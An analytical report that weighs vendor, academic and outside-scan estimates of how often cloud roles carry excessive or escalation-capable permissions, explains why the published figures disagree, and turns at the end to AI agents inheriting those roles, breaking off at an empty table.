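Tenable compares this pattern to the stacked blocks of Jenga. A provider builds its notebook service on its virtual machines, and the notebook inherits the machine's default account. Customers see only the notebook service's settings and may not know that the underlying account can change most of the project. Tenable's *The AI Security Dilemma* notes that the same can happen with root access, which gives full control of the machine. Root access to a notebook doesn't give control of the cloud account,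 but whoever has it can use the notebook's role.

A single default can therefore give thousands of accounts the same excess permissions. If 10,000 organisations set up a service and 77 percent keep its default on at least one notebook, 7,700 have those permissions even if none of them wrote a bad policy. An attacker who works out how to exploit them in one account can try the same steps in the others.

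Providers can also reduce excess permissions on a large scale, but the effect depends on where the permissions are kept. When a role uses a policy that AWS maintains, AWS can edit that policy for every customer at once, at the risk of breaking programs that rely on it. When a set-up tool has written a separate policy into each account, a better template protects only new roles, so a count that includes old roles will fall slowly even after the provider fixes the template.

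### Tenable's commercial interest

Tenable sells software that finds unused roles and excessive permissions. *Identity Is the New Perimeter* follows each problem with the Tenable features that address it, and the blog post on the 2026 findings ends in much the same way. The product also assigns the severity grades, so a customer who accepts them as a measure of risk has a reason to buy it.

This interest is clearest in the wording, which is stronger in the press releases, and in Tenable's preference for reporting percentages of organisations. In the 2024 data, for example, 38 percent of organisations had a toxic trilogy, but only about 1 percent of workloads did. Tenable has not announced what share of the roles open to AI services are critical. That share could be similarly small.

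There is less reason to suspect that Tenable exaggerated the underlying data. It announced that the shares for access keys and toxic trilogies had fallen, which doesn't help to sell a security product. Its result for AI services is only 18 percent, even though it used the unit of counting that produces the largest numbers. Aqua and Unit 42 independently found broad default roles, though Aqua and Unit 42's parent company also sell cloud security software. AWS confirms in its own instructions that its toolkit creates roles automatically.

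The 13 percent is therefore a credible rough estimate of the share of Tenable's customers that have at least one role that an AI service can take on and that has administrator access or can obtain it. Like Datadog's customers, they may be more careful than other companies. The result would be much more useful if Tenable published how many organisations it studied and what share of these roles had been used in the past 90 days.

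## Academic studies and scans from outside

University researchers have no security product to sell, but they also can't read customers' accounts. They have mostly tested detection tools on configurations with known flaws or searched published code for excessive permissions. Security companies have also scanned from outside for roles that a stranger could take on. No peer-reviewed study appears to estimate how common escalation-capable permissions are in live cloud accounts.

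### Tools tested on known cases

Hu and Khurshid generated 2,500 artificial configurations for the project in which their graph search found every escalation, and trained part of their system on 2,000 of them. The other 500, the 31 public test cases and the two real configurations all contained an escalation, because the researchers had built or chosen them to contain one. The results measure how many escalations each tool misses, but not how many accounts have one. They also can't measure how often a tool raises a false alarm, since a program that reported an escalation in every configuration would also have missed none.

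Hu and Khurshid write that their artificial configurations closely match the scale of real ones, which is roughly true of identities (137 on average, against 204 in the two real configurations) and permissions (1,282 against 1,854) but not of connections (1,225 against 18,321). More connections give permissions more ways to spread, so a tool's score on the artificial set may be a poor guide to its performance in a large company.

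Ilia Shevrin and Oded Margalit presented another detector at USENIX Security 2023. According to Hu and Khurshid, it uses model checking, which explores sequences of actions to see whether any leads to a forbidden result. It mainly covers the 21 escalation methods that Rhino Security Labs published. Hu and Khurshid could not compare it with their own tool because the detector's code is not public.

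*Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) describes a way to repair access policies. The researchers wrote rules that a good set of policies should satisfy, and a program searched for policies that met them while removing access to data that users don't need for their work. They tested it on eight real data sets and several synthetic ones. The study covers unneeded access to data, so the results don't show how many of the eight organisations had an escalation path.

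### Permissions in published serverless code

A serverless application consists of small functions that the provider runs on demand, for example in Lambda. Developers who use the Serverless Framework, a popular tool for deploying such applications, can list the functions' permissions in a file next to the code. Researchers can therefore compare the permissions the code needs with those the developer granted, without access to anyone's account.

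In a preprint from July 2026, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, did this for 789 AWS applications with 1,293 functions, all from public GitHub repositories. Their tool works as follows:

1. It reads which permissions the developer granted to each function.
2. It traces each function's code and lists the requests the code makes to AWS services.
3. It looks up the permission each request needs in a table that the researchers compiled from AWS's documentation.
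4. It adds back some granted permissions that the trace may have missed, such as another read permission on a service the function already reads from.
5. It counts the remaining permissions as excess.

The tool found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7 percent. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The average was 683 because some policies use wildcards, such as an asterisk that allows every action in a service. The 184 applications with wildcards averaged 2,878 permissions and held 98 percent of the total, while the other 605 averaged 15.

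The paper's main figure, that 99.65 percent of granted permissions are unnecessary, comes from adding up permissions across all applications, so it mostly reflects those with wildcards. Microsoft's 1 percent may likewise mostly reflect administrators.

The paper also overstates some reductions, because it counts granted permissions once per function but needed permissions only once per application. One photo application gave the same 29 permissions to each of 18 functions, 522 in total. The tool removed seven of the 29, leaving 22 per function. The paper reports this as a cut from 522 to 22, or 95.8 percent. Counting both per function gives a cut from 522 to 396, or 24 percent. Correcting this would probably change the headline figure little, since the average application in the study has only 1.6 functions.

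The figures for privilege escalation are less reliable. The paper reports escalation permissions in 21.4 percent of its 789 applications, which would be about 169. Later it gives the number as 93 and calls this 18.8 percent, but 93 is 11.8 percent of 789. The abstract describes the 18.8 percent as applications with *unnecessary* escalation permissions, but 19 applications needed theirs. If those 19 are among the 93, then 74 applications, or 9.4 percent, had escalation permissions they did not need.

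Yeboah-Duako and Datta classified each permission by keywords in its name, so whichever number is right, it is not a count of applications that could take over an account. Read literally, their rules treat `sts:GetCallerIdentity` as an escalation permission, although it only lets a program find out which identity it is using. They also count `ec2:CreateSecurityGroup`, which creates a set of firewall rules, and permission to pass a role even if the function cannot start anything that would use the role. But they would apparently miss `iam:CreateAccessKey`, which can give an attacker a permanent key for another user.

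Administrator access is easier to recognise. Seven applications, or 0.9 percent, allowed all actions on all resources.

The researchers also tested whether applications still worked with fewer permissions. They chose five applications, could not deploy one, and tried 31 functions from the other four. On AWS, 15 functions kept working, six failed under both the original and the reduced policies, and one stopped working. The researchers could not deploy the remaining nine. Across this test and another on an AWS emulator, they attributed only one failure to the reduced permissions. This is encouraging, but 15 working functions are a small basis for advice to thousands of companies.

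Yeboah-Duako and Datta emailed the owners of the five projects on 2 June 2026. They avoided public messages, which could have alerted attackers, and had received no reply when they wrote the paper.

### Kubernetes settings and pipeline tokens

Studies of other published code measure permissions outside the cloud account. *KubeCap* (2026) examined Linux capabilities, which divide a machine's administrator powers into smaller parts, in two existing collections of open-source Kubernetes projects. The safest practice is to remove all capabilities from a program and add back only those it needs. In one collection, 7 of the 52 projects that defined containers (packaged programs that Kubernetes runs) removed all capabilities, as did 2 of 15 in the other.

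Capabilities affect how easily an intruder can get from a program to the machine it runs on. They grant no permissions in the cloud account, although an intruder who reaches the machine may be able to use its role. The samples are also too small to support strong conclusions about Kubernetes users in general.

*KubeFence* (2025) measured how much further customers could tighten permissions inside Kubernetes. Its program analyses an application's published set-up code and blocks every feature the application does not use. For several popular applications, this reduced the attack surface by 35 percent on average compared with Kubernetes' own permission system. The figure does not show what share of clusters have dangerous permissions.

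GitHub, the code-hosting site, runs automated jobs called workflows, which many companies use to test and deploy software. Each job receives a token for working with its repository. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2 percent of workflows did not specify what the token may do. The paper describes GitHub's default as full write access and cites an earlier, smaller study that found excess permissions in 99.8 percent of cases. A repository's settings can restrict the default, but workflow files do not show those settings. The token gives access to the repository, not the cloud, so to reach the cloud, an intruder would have to use it to change code that a later job deploys.

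### Why a template is not a running account

A template is a file from which a customer can create cloud resources, and its permissions have no effect until someone deploys it. One of the five applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied closely is a starter project for the Serverless Framework. It counts once, whether thousands of people have deployed it or nobody runs it today. The researchers also required repositories to have at least ten stars, which are bookmarks from other GitHub users. This requirement may favour teaching examples over the software that companies run.

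A template also describes only a small part of an account. It usually doesn't show whether the account contains an administrator role to pass, or whether guardrails would block the escalation. A customer may narrow the template's policy before deploying it, or attach a much broader one afterwards.

The share of applications with excess permissions also depends on which applications were counted. Of the 2,244 AWS applications in the three programming languages the tool could analyse, 1,358 set no permissions of their own, so the researchers left them out. If none of those had excess permissions, including them would lower the share from 47.7 percent to about 18 percent. Some may have had excess permissions, though, since an application without its own policy can still run under a role that someone set up elsewhere.

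A published file can even look safe when the deployed role is not. Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) describes a role belonging to the UK's Government Digital Service. The file that defined it restricted access to one repository and contained a second restriction with the same label. When Terraform turned the file into a policy, it kept only the last restriction, so the role accepted requests from strangers. Datadog found the mistake by testing the live role.

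### Roles that strangers could take on

The British role was meant for a GitHub workflow. Since 2021, a workflow has been able to identify itself to AWS with a short-lived signed token, using a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC), so the customer does not have to store a permanent key at GitHub. The customer creates a role that accepts GitHub's tokens, with a condition that names the repository. Without that condition, a workflow in anyone's repository can take on the role, because GitHub issues tokens to all its users.

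In 2023, several groups looked for cloud roles that unrelated GitHub workflows could assume. Datadog collected the identifiers of more than 500 roles from public code and tested them. Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* extended the search to Google Cloud. *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* reports work by Tinder's security researchers, who had expected the mistake to be rare.

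| Scan | What it covered | What it found | How owners heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog Security Labs | Over 500 roles from more than 275 AWS accounts | "A number of" open roles | Datadog told the maintainers when it could find contact details |
| Rezonate | Public repositories connected to AWS or Google Cloud | Dozens of repositories with the mistake | Rezonate notified the organisations it could recognise |
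| Tinder | Roles used in public workflows | Several organisations within hours, including AWS itself | Tinder reported AWS's roles to AWS, which fixed them |

None of these results is a hit rate, because Datadog reported how many roles it tested but not how many were open. Some of the 500 roles may no longer have existed or may never have accepted GitHub's tokens. AWS would have refused those requests, so the share of open roles was probably higher among working GitHub roles than among all 500. But the scan covered only roles whose identifiers someone had left in public code, and people who are careless about that may be careless about conditions too.

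An open role also doesn't necessarily give an attacker administrator access. Datadog notes that deployment roles are often highly privileged, but the British one could only read and change code stored in one AWS account. The Government Digital Service said an attacker could not have used the role to alter its websites immediately, because the stored code was a backup. Datadog reported the role on 9 May 2023, and the service fixed it within 26 hours and checked its logs for misuse.

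Researchers scanning from outside can show that a role is open, but they can't responsibly go much further. To measure how many open roles allow escalation, they would have to explore strangers' accounts with credentials they were never meant to have.

Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* describes changes that followed the 2023 research, and since June 2025 AWS has refused to create roles with this flaw. Older roles can still have it, according to Datadog, so a new scan would mainly measure how many flawed old roles customers have left in place. The problem also affects services other than GitHub. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* discusses four vendors whose customers had made similar mistakes.

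In other cases the customer made no mistake. Datadog Security Labs researchers tested over 8,000 role identifiers from public code for a similar weakness involving Cognito, AWS's sign-in service (*Amplified exposure*, 2024). More than 90 percent of the vulnerable roles had similar names, which the researchers traced to AWS Amplify, a tool for building web and mobile applications. When a developer removed the sign-in feature from a project, Amplify rewrote the trust policies of the project's roles to let anyone take them on. An older version created roles that were open from the start.

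Datadog told AWS on 9 January 2024, and AWS released a corrected version of the tool the same day. AWS later blocked outsiders from using the existing roles, so the fix didn't depend on thousands of customers reading a warning. Datadog also contacted its own affected customers.

### When a trusted name becomes available

A condition that names the right repository can become unsafe later. *Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) describes how this can happen when a company closes or renames its GitHub account but leaves behind a role that trusts one of its repositories. Someone else could register the old account name, create a repository with the same name as the trusted one and receive tokens that match the condition.

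Skverer works for Astrix Security, which sells software for managing programs' identities. One of his two data sources was its customers' cloud accounts, where 14 percent of the GitHub account names trusted by AWS roles were unregistered, as were 24 percent of those trusted in Azure. On average, more than 12 identities trusted each abandoned name. He estimates that around 8 percent of identities were affected, regardless of their age.

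He also searched public workflows over six months. About 10,000 connected to one of the three large clouds:

| Cloud | Workflows | Showing the cloud identity openly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 3,710 | 814 | 22% |
| Azure | 4,794 | 45 | 1% |
| Google Cloud | 1,789 | 514 | 29% |

Searches of public workflows would therefore miss nearly four in five of the AWS roles and almost all of the Azure identities that those workflows use. They would also miss everything in private repositories.

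From the search, Skverer estimated that eight abandoned cloud identities become available to attackers every month. He multiplied about 60 deleted GitHub names a month by the 13 percent of workflows that show their cloud identity. This assumes that owners of deleted names exposed their identities as often as everyone else, and that the roles still existed. The article does not report that he took on any of the roles, so eight is an estimate of opportunities, not a count of successful tests. His figure of about a million new workflows a year is wrong, because his own rate of 300 a day gives about 110,000.

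Skverer reported the problem to GitHub in February 2025. In May 2026, GitHub began adding a random identifier to its tokens, so that a new owner of an old name no longer matches. GitLab, a competing site with the same weakness, first dismissed his report as theoretical but later reopened the case and released a fix.

### Why there is no random sample

A random sample would need a list of accounts to draw from, and providers don't publish one. Researchers can assemble partial lists. tl;dr sec summarises a project that collected about 215,000 valid AWS account numbers, mostly from public code. Those accounts are not a random sample, because whether an account's number becomes public depends on the habits of the people who use it.

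Outsiders can also learn very little from an account number. ramimac.me's *AWS OIDC Provider Enumeration* (2024) explains that they can use it to find out whether an account accepts sign-ins from a particular service, such as GitHub. That could show how many accounts on a list connect to GitHub, but not what their roles may do, because reading an account's policies requires the owner's consent.

Asking for consent would introduce a new bias. Suppose researchers could draw 1,000 AWS accounts at random, 100 owners agreed to take part, and 20 of those accounts had an escalation path. The rate among participants would be 20 percent, but the rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2 to 92 percent, because nothing would be known about the 900 accounts whose owners refused.

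Hu and Khurshid designed a version of their tool that might persuade more owners to agree. The owner chooses which identities to disclose, under anonymous labels, and the program asks whether a given identity has a given permission. The owner may decline any question. With up to 100 questions, the program found 73 percent of the escalations in the artificial test set, and it found both real escalations within 60. Another program answered the questions in these tests, so they don't show how many real companies would answer.

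Cloud providers are better placed to produce a count. AWS stores the policies of all its customers and already checks new roles for the GitHub mistake. It could report how many accounts contain a role with a known escalation path without revealing anyone's policies. Its count would also include the many customers who have never bought a security product.

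## Why the counts disagree, and whether matters are improving

Microsoft reported that more than half of the identities in its customers' clouds had full access in 2023. In September 2024, Datadog found administrator access on fewer than 1 percent of AWS virtual machines. Full access and administrator access give much the same power, yet the two results differ by a factor of more than 50.

Other counts are hard to place between these two. Orca Security, which sells cloud scanning software, reports in its *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025) that 24 percent of organisations have Lambda programs with administrator permissions, and 76 percent have an internet-facing asset from which an attacker could move on to others. Intruder (2026), which sells tools for finding security weaknesses, announced that policies allowing privilege escalation affect 83 percent on AWS, apparently meaning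 83 percent of its customers' AWS accounts.

In the table, "unclear" means that the published method doesn't settle whether the researchers took guardrails into account.

| Source | Year | Unit | Sample | What qualifies | Guardrails considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | 2023 | AWS virtual machine | Thousands of security customers | Can escalate to administrator | No | 7.2% |
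| Datadog | 2024 | AWS virtual machine | Thousands of customers of three products | Can escalate to administrator | Unclear | 2.8% |
| Datadog | 2024 | AWS virtual machine | Same | Administrator access | Unclear | Under 1% |
| Datadog | 2024 | Google Cloud virtual machine | Same | Default account can edit the project or read all storage | Partly | 33% |
| Datadog | 2024 | Vendor integration | Same | Vendor can read all data or take over the account | Unclear | 10% |
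| Microsoft | 2021 | Enterprise | Over 150 risk assessments | Has an AWS identity able to make itself super admin | Unclear | Over half |
| Microsoft | 2024 | Identity, perhaps averaged by organisation | Customers of its permissions product | Access to all permissions and resources | Unclear | Over 50% |
| Unit 42 | 2022 | Identity | Over 200 organisations | Has a permission unused for 60 days | Unclear | 99% |
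| Wiz | After SolarWinds | Organisation | Over 1,300 AWS accounts | Has a vendor able to take over an account | Unclear | 76% |
| Tenable | 2024 | Identity | Probably dozens or hundreds of organisations | Critical or high excessive permissions | Unclear | 23% |
| Tenable | 2026 | Organisation | Number unpublished | Has an external account able to obtain critical permissions | Unclear | 53% |
| Tenable | 2026 | Organisation | Same | Has a critical role open to an AI service | Unclear | 13% |
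| Orca Security | 2025 | Organisation | Number unpublished | Has a public asset that enables lateral movement | Unclear | 76% |
| Orca Security | 2025 | Organisation | Same | Has Lambda programs with administrator permissions | Unclear | 24% |
| Intruder | 2026 | AWS account | 3,000 customers across three clouds | Has a policy that allows escalation | Unclear | 83% |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | 2026 | Published application | 789 applications | Allows all actions on all resources | No | 0.9% |

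Every result above 50 percent is a share of organisations or accounts, except Microsoft's and Unit 42's shares of identities. The results for machines, integrations and applications are all much lower.

### Microsoft's half and Datadog's 1 percent

The mix of providers explains very little of the difference between Microsoft's figure, which covers AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and Datadog's, which covers only AWS. An earlier Microsoft report put the share of super admins at over 45 percent in Azure and over 70 percent in Google Cloud, so a sample with few AWS identities would have a high average. But AWS is unlikely to be a tiny part of any large sample. In Orca Security's data, 82 percent of organisations use AWS, 54 percent Azure and 35 percent Google Cloud. If Microsoft's identities followed those proportions, about 45 percent of the AWS identities would need full access to bring the total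 to Microsoft's 50 percent. The same is true if 60 percent of the identities were in Azure and 20 percent in each of the others.

Abandoned identities are another possible reason the counts disagree, because an administrator role that nobody uses runs no machine and so never enters Datadog's count, but excluding idle identities would raise Microsoft's figure if Tenable's idle rate applies. Tenable found that only about half of the identities with critical permissions had gone unused for 90 days, while Microsoft's 2023 report classed over 60 percent of identities as inactive. In a group of 100 identities, suppose 50 are super identities and 60 are inactive. If half of the super identities were idle, the other 25 would be 63 percent of the 40 active identities. Even if 49 were idle, the one left would be 2.5 percent of the active identities.

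The unit matters more, because Microsoft counted people as well as programs, and people hold administrator access more often. In one of Tenable's charts for AWS, 35 percent of human identities had critical permissions, compared with 5 percent of non-human ones. Vendors disagree on this, though. Digitalisation World's *Machine identities outnumber humans 40,000 to 1* reports Sysdig's finding that machine identities are 7.5 times riskier than human ones. The effect on an overall percentage depends on how many programs a company counts for each person, and those ratios vary widely. Orca found an average of 50 to one. Sysdig (2026) puts people at 2.8 percent of identities, or about 35 programs per person, a year after it published a ratio of up to 40,000 to one.

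Suppose every person in a company is an administrator and no program is. At five programs per person, the ratio in Microsoft's totals, 17 percent of identities would have full access. At Orca's ratio it would be 2 percent, and at 40,000 programs per person it would round to zero.

Microsoft may have calculated a share for each organisation and then averaged the shares, which could widen the gap further. For example, nine small firms might each have 20 identities, 11 of them with full access, while one large company has 10,000 identities, 100 of them with full access. The average share across the ten companies would be about 50 percent, but only about 2 percent of all their identities would have full access. So Microsoft's and Datadog's results could both be right for the same set of companies.

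Cybersecurity Law Report's *Restricting Super Users and Zombie IDs to Increase Cloud Security* multiplies the percentage by Microsoft's total of 209 million identities and calls the result "a mind-boggling situation". In the example with ten companies, the same multiplication would give 25 times the true number of administrators.

The two definitions also differ in strictness. Datadog's test for administrator access excludes a role with full control of 20 separate services, even though such a role can do almost as much damage as an administrator. Microsoft published no test for super identities, so its count may include such roles, along with identities that have Google Cloud's Editor role.

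Differences between customers could also affect the counts, but probably much less. Microsoft and Unit 42 studied different sets of customers and found that identities used similarly small shares of their permissions. Those figures would probably be further apart if the choice of customers could change a result fiftyfold.

The most likely explanation is that Microsoft averaged across organisations, included human users and used a looser definition. The published methods directly support the point about human users, but the other two points are only inferred from them. Datadog's figure is the better guide to what an intruder on an AWS machine would find, because an outsider could repeat Datadog's test.

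### From one machine to a whole organisation

The gap between Datadog's 2.8 percent and the organisation-level figures is easier to explain. The calculation is the same as for vendor roles. If a share *p* of machines can escalate, independently of one another, the chance that an organisation with *n* machines has at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Machines in the organisation | If 1% of machines qualify | If 2.8% of machines qualify |
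|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 25 | 22% | 51% |
| 100 | 63% | 94% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A vendor could therefore report "2.8 percent of machines" or "94 percent of organisations" for the same set of accounts, and both figures would be correct.

Intruder's 83 percent could also arise without large fleets. If 2.8 percent of machines can escalate, an account with 62 independent machines would have an 83 percent chance of containing at least one that can. Intruder also counted policies, which people and other programs can hold, so it had more chances of finding a case in each account. Its data cover more than a year, and if it counted every account that had the problem at any time in that period, the share would be higher than on any single day.

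The denominator of the 83 percent is also uncertain. Intruder reports "permissive ingress to sensitive ports", meaning firewall rules that let outsiders reach those ports, at 84 percent on AWS, but permissive firewalls as a whole at 83 percent. A category must be at least as common as any problem within it, so Intruder either filed this problem under another heading or calculated the two percentages from different totals.

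Like vendor roles, machines are not independent in practice. Developers usually copy a template or launch a group of identical machines under one role, rather than choosing a role for each machine. Orca found that 12 percent of organisations had at least one permissive role attached to more than 50 machines. If each role has a 2.8 percent chance of allowing escalation, an organisation with 100 machines, each with its own role, has a 94 percent chance of having at least one dangerous machine. If every ten machines share a role, that chance falls to 25 percent.

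Datadog's figures on IMDSv2, the safer way for machines to fetch credentials, show how strongly settings cluster within organisations. In 2024, customers required it on 32 percent of machines. If each machine's setting were independent, an organisation with 20 machines would have about a one in eight billion chance of requiring it on all of them. Yet 23 percent of organisations required it on all their machines, and 22 percent on none. Some of these organisations have only one or two machines, but company-wide habits must explain most of the clustering.

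Because of that clustering, the share of organisations with this weakness is hardly higher than the share of machines with it. In 2024, 68 percent of machines lacked the protection, and 77 percent of organisations had at least one such machine. In Datadog's 2022 study, the figures were 93 percent of machines and 95 percent of organisations.

Escalation-capable roles might cluster just as much or much less. If every organisation had 100 machines, the machines that can escalate could all belong to 2.8 percent of organisations, or every organisation could have two or three. Differences in organisation size also matter. If half of organisations had five machines and half had 500, the formula that assumes independence would give 57 percent of organisations at least one machine that can escalate, although the average organisation would have over 250 machines.

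This affects how to read Orca's 76 percent. Orca describes lateral movement as using one cloud asset to exploit another, but doesn't list the permissions or settings it looked for. Datadog found permissions for lateral movement on 4.3 percent of AWS machines in 2024 and open ports on 7 percent in 2023. If the two were unrelated, 0.3 percent of machines would have both, and an organisation with about 470 independently configured machines would have a 76 percent chance of having at least one such machine. Orca counted every kind of cloud asset, and a company of moderate size can have thousands. Its finding could therefore hold even if only a fraction of 1 percent of assets were both public and useful for lateral movement. The share could also be much higher if those assets are concentrated in some organisations.

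Comparisons by company size mislead in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Weak IAM affects up to 98% of cloud environments* (2026) reports from Intruder's data that weak IAM controls affect 87 percent of small organisations, 95 percent of midmarket ones and 98 percent of large enterprises, and concludes that IAM is the only category that gets harder with scale. But if every identity had the same independent chance of a weak control, having about twice as many identities would be enough to raise the share from 87 to 98 percent. Large enterprises surely have far more than twice as many users and roles as small firms, so a typical identity in a large enterprise could well be safer.

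### Which way the biases push

Several features of the counts make escalation look more common than it is:

- ignoring guardrails
- counting permission to pass a role without checking for a powerful role to pass
- reporting shares of organisations instead of identities
- scanning companies for the first time, as Microsoft did for its early reports

Others make it look rarer:

- using a fixed list of dangerous permissions
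- checking one identity at a time, without following chains of roles
- looking only for permissions granted on all resources
- leaving out vendors that are missing from public lists

We can roughly estimate how much some of these biases affect Datadog's 2023 figure of 7.2 percent. If 40 percent of the machines were in organisations with service control policies, and every one of those policies blocked escalation, the true share would be 4.3 percent. If instead Datadog's list missed a third of the machines that could escalate, which is within the range of miss rates that Hu and Khurshid found for list-based tools, the true share would be about 11 percent. The real corrections are probably smaller and partly cancel out. Even these extremes differ by less than a factor of three, so the biases matter much less than the choice of unit.

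The 40 percent figure, which comes from tl;dr sec's summary of Datadog's 2025 edition, may be wrong. Datadog's 2026 edition gives 40 percent as the 2025 share of organisations with a data perimeter of any kind, and only 0.7 percent for perimeters set up with service control policies. The summary may have reported a separate finding about service control policies, or mistaken the data perimeter figure for one. If fewer than 40 percent of companies use service control policies, Datadog's decision to ignore them mattered less.

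Nobody has established whether customers of security products are safer or less safe than other companies. Datadog assumed that they were more mature, but they could equally be companies that have just had a breach or failed an audit. There is a small clue in its figures for IMDSv2, the safer method. In 2023, when the sample contained only security customers, they required IMDSv2 on 21 percent of machines. Any of those machines still running in September 2024 were more than a year old or close to it, yet customers required IMDSv2 on only 10 percent of machines older than a year. The drop could mean that the customers added in 2024 were less careful, as Datadog's assumption would predict, or that well-configured machines get replaced sooner.

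The vendors benefit from alarming figures, and this mostly affects which results they publish and how they word them. Tenable prefers to report the share of organisations with at least one case, and Orca reports nearly all its identity findings that way.

### Opinion surveys

Some widely quoted figures come from questionnaires, which record what people report rather than which permissions their accounts contain. Expert Insights' *69% Of Organizations Hit by Identity-Related Cloud Incidents, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a late-2025 survey of 1,163 IT and security professionals by the security company Fortinet and the research group Cybersecurity Insiders. Of those surveyed, 69 percent reported identity and access incidents in the previous twelve months, and 77 percent ranked identity as their top cloud risk.

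These answers show what security staff notice and worry about, but not how many identities can escalate their privileges. An identity incident may be a stolen password for a user with hardly any permissions, and a company full of shadow administrators may not have had an incident yet. Staff also can't report permissions they don't know about, and over 90 percent of the security teams in Wiz's study were unaware of what their vendors could do. Telemetry can count permissions the customer doesn't know about, but the counts depend on the definitions used by the vendor that collects it.

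Comparisons over time are especially risky. Permiso (2026), which sells identity security software and surveyed over 500 professionals, reports that "comprehensive identity visibility" fell from 93 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2025. Permiso calls this the largest correction it has recorded, but also explains that it changed the question. In 2024 it asked whether organisations kept a comprehensive inventory of identities, and in 2025 whether they had comprehensive visibility, which means following what identities do in real time. A company could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the 47-point fall is not evidence of any change.

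Permiso's respondents also expressed 95 percent confidence in their inventory of non-human identities with access to critical systems, but only 27 percent had fully automated both finding and managing such identities. Half of organisations found new ones only through periodic audits or during incidents, so they cannot know the permissions of every identity they have.

Survey series can also change focus. Palo Alto Networks (2026) rebuilt the questionnaire for the sixth edition of its annual cloud security survey around the effects of AI. The survey covered 2,800 professionals, all at organisations with at least 500 employees and 100 million dollars in revenue. A large sample makes one year's answers more precise, but it doesn't make them comparable with answers to different questions.

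### What the trends show

The series based on telemetry have their own breaks, but a few can be followed for two or more editions:

| Series | Change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| AWS machines able to escalate (Datadog) | 7.2% to 2.8%, 2023–2024 | Wider sample, possibly the test |
| Google Cloud machines with sensitive permissions (Datadog) | 37% to 33% to 23%, 2023–2025 | Wider sample in 2024, probably a wider test in 2025 |
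| Organisations with risky unused or old access keys (Tenable) | 84% to 65%, 2024–2025 data | Possibly the customers |
| Organisations with machines in the management account (Datadog) | 6% to 9% to 14%, 2024–2026 | More companies use AWS Organizations |
| AWS users with access keys whose key is over three years old (Datadog) | 20% to 30%, 2023–2026 | Wider sample, more companies do without such users |
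| Organisations with administrator Lambda programs (Orca) | About 19% to 24%, to 2025 | Probably more programs per organisation |

The fall in Google Cloud is the best supported, because it continued across three editions even though Datadog probably widened its test.

The fall in the AWS figure rests on only two editions. The wider sample was already an unlikely cause, and figures on public storage make it less likely still. Datadog found that 1.5 percent of AWS storage buckets were public in 2023 and 1.48 percent in 2024. To explain the fall, newcomers to the sample would need much better permissions but the same record on storage, which is possible but odd. The AWS figure therefore probably did fall, but the size of the fall is less certain because Datadog may also have changed its test.

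The number of machines able to escalate privileges can also grow while their share falls. At a company with average shares, the number on AWS would have risen only if the fleet had grown more than 2.6-fold in a year, which is rare. On Google Cloud, the fleet would have had to grow more than 1.6-fold over two years, which a fast-growing company could easily do.

Tafani-Dereeper wrote in 2025 that organisations were gaining "more precise control over IAM permissions" in all three clouds. The Google Cloud figures support this claim for that platform. The latest figure supporting it for AWS is the 2024 count.

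Some of the rising figures don't show that companies have become more careless. A 30 percent increase in the number of Lambda programs would explain Orca's rise from about 19 to 24 percent for those with administrator permissions, if each program remained as likely as before to have them. By the same arithmetic, a 12 percent increase in assets would be enough to explain why Orca's 76 percent figure is 4 points higher than a year earlier.

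The rise in old keys may be a side effect of improvement. Datadog's percentage covers only users who have an active key. Suppose 100 users have keys and 20 of those keys are more than three years old. If the company moves 33 users with newer keys to single sign-on, which gives people temporary access without a permanent key, the share of old keys rises to about 30 percent even though the number of old keys hasn't changed. Datadog found that the share of organisations relying only on federated sign-in of this kind for the AWS console rose from 55 to 63 percent between 2024 and 2026. But an organisation can change how people sign in without removing their access keys, and Datadog hasn't published the number of keys, so part of the rise may be due to neglect.

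Machines in management accounts are the clearest case of something getting worse, although that series doesn't measure the machines' permissions.

Better tests could also make future counts rise. *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Datadog's median number of serious software flaws per cloud workload rose from four in May to 14 in June. Customers' software cannot have become that much worse in a month, so most of the flaws must already have been there. Datadog's 2023 escalation test covered 13 combinations of permissions, while its researchers' public catalogue had 65 paths by the end of 2025. A new count using the whole catalogue would probably find more AWS machines that can escalate their privileges, even if no customer had changed a policy.

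Datadog found that customers required IMDSv2 on 7 percent of AWS machines in 2022, 21 percent in 2023 and 32 percent in 2024, and Tafani-Dereeper puts the 2025 figure at about half. This trend is easier to trust than some others because it tracks a single setting, the rise continued through four editions, and newer machines required IMDSv2 more often than older ones each time Datadog compared them, as one would expect when AWS improves its defaults. A role that allows escalation is therefore somewhat harder to abuse on an AWS machine now, whatever has happened to the number of such roles.

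## What the counts imply for AI agents given existing roles

IMDSv2 makes it harder for an outsider to steal a machine's credentials. It doesn't restrict programs already running on the machine, because they can request the credentials at any time. An AI agent running there is one such program, in which a language model carries out a task by choosing which tools to use or commands to run. Companies often give agents roles that people or ordinary programs already use, so the agents also get any excess permissions in those roles.

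### How an agent gets its permissions

An agent on a developer's laptop normally uses the developer's own credentials. The developer chooses which ones, whether the agent runs AWS commands directly or goes through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents using the shared Model Context Protocol. In an April 2026 security post, AWS warns that developers often choose their own administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role. AWS presents its managed MCP servers as a way for agents to work with the permissions a customer already has. This saves setting up a separate system, but agents inherit every mistake in the existing permissions.

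An agent on a virtual machine usually acts under the machine's role, and an agent in a Kubernetes cluster can by default obtain the role of the node it runs on. An agent in a build pipeline, which automatically tests and deploys software, acts under the pipeline's role, and that role must be able to change running systems.

A company can also create a role for the agent. On AgentCore, the customer cannot use the service's settings to narrow this execution role for a single run. An agent run by an outside vendor would typically access the account through a third-party integration role.

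| Agent acts under | Closest count | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
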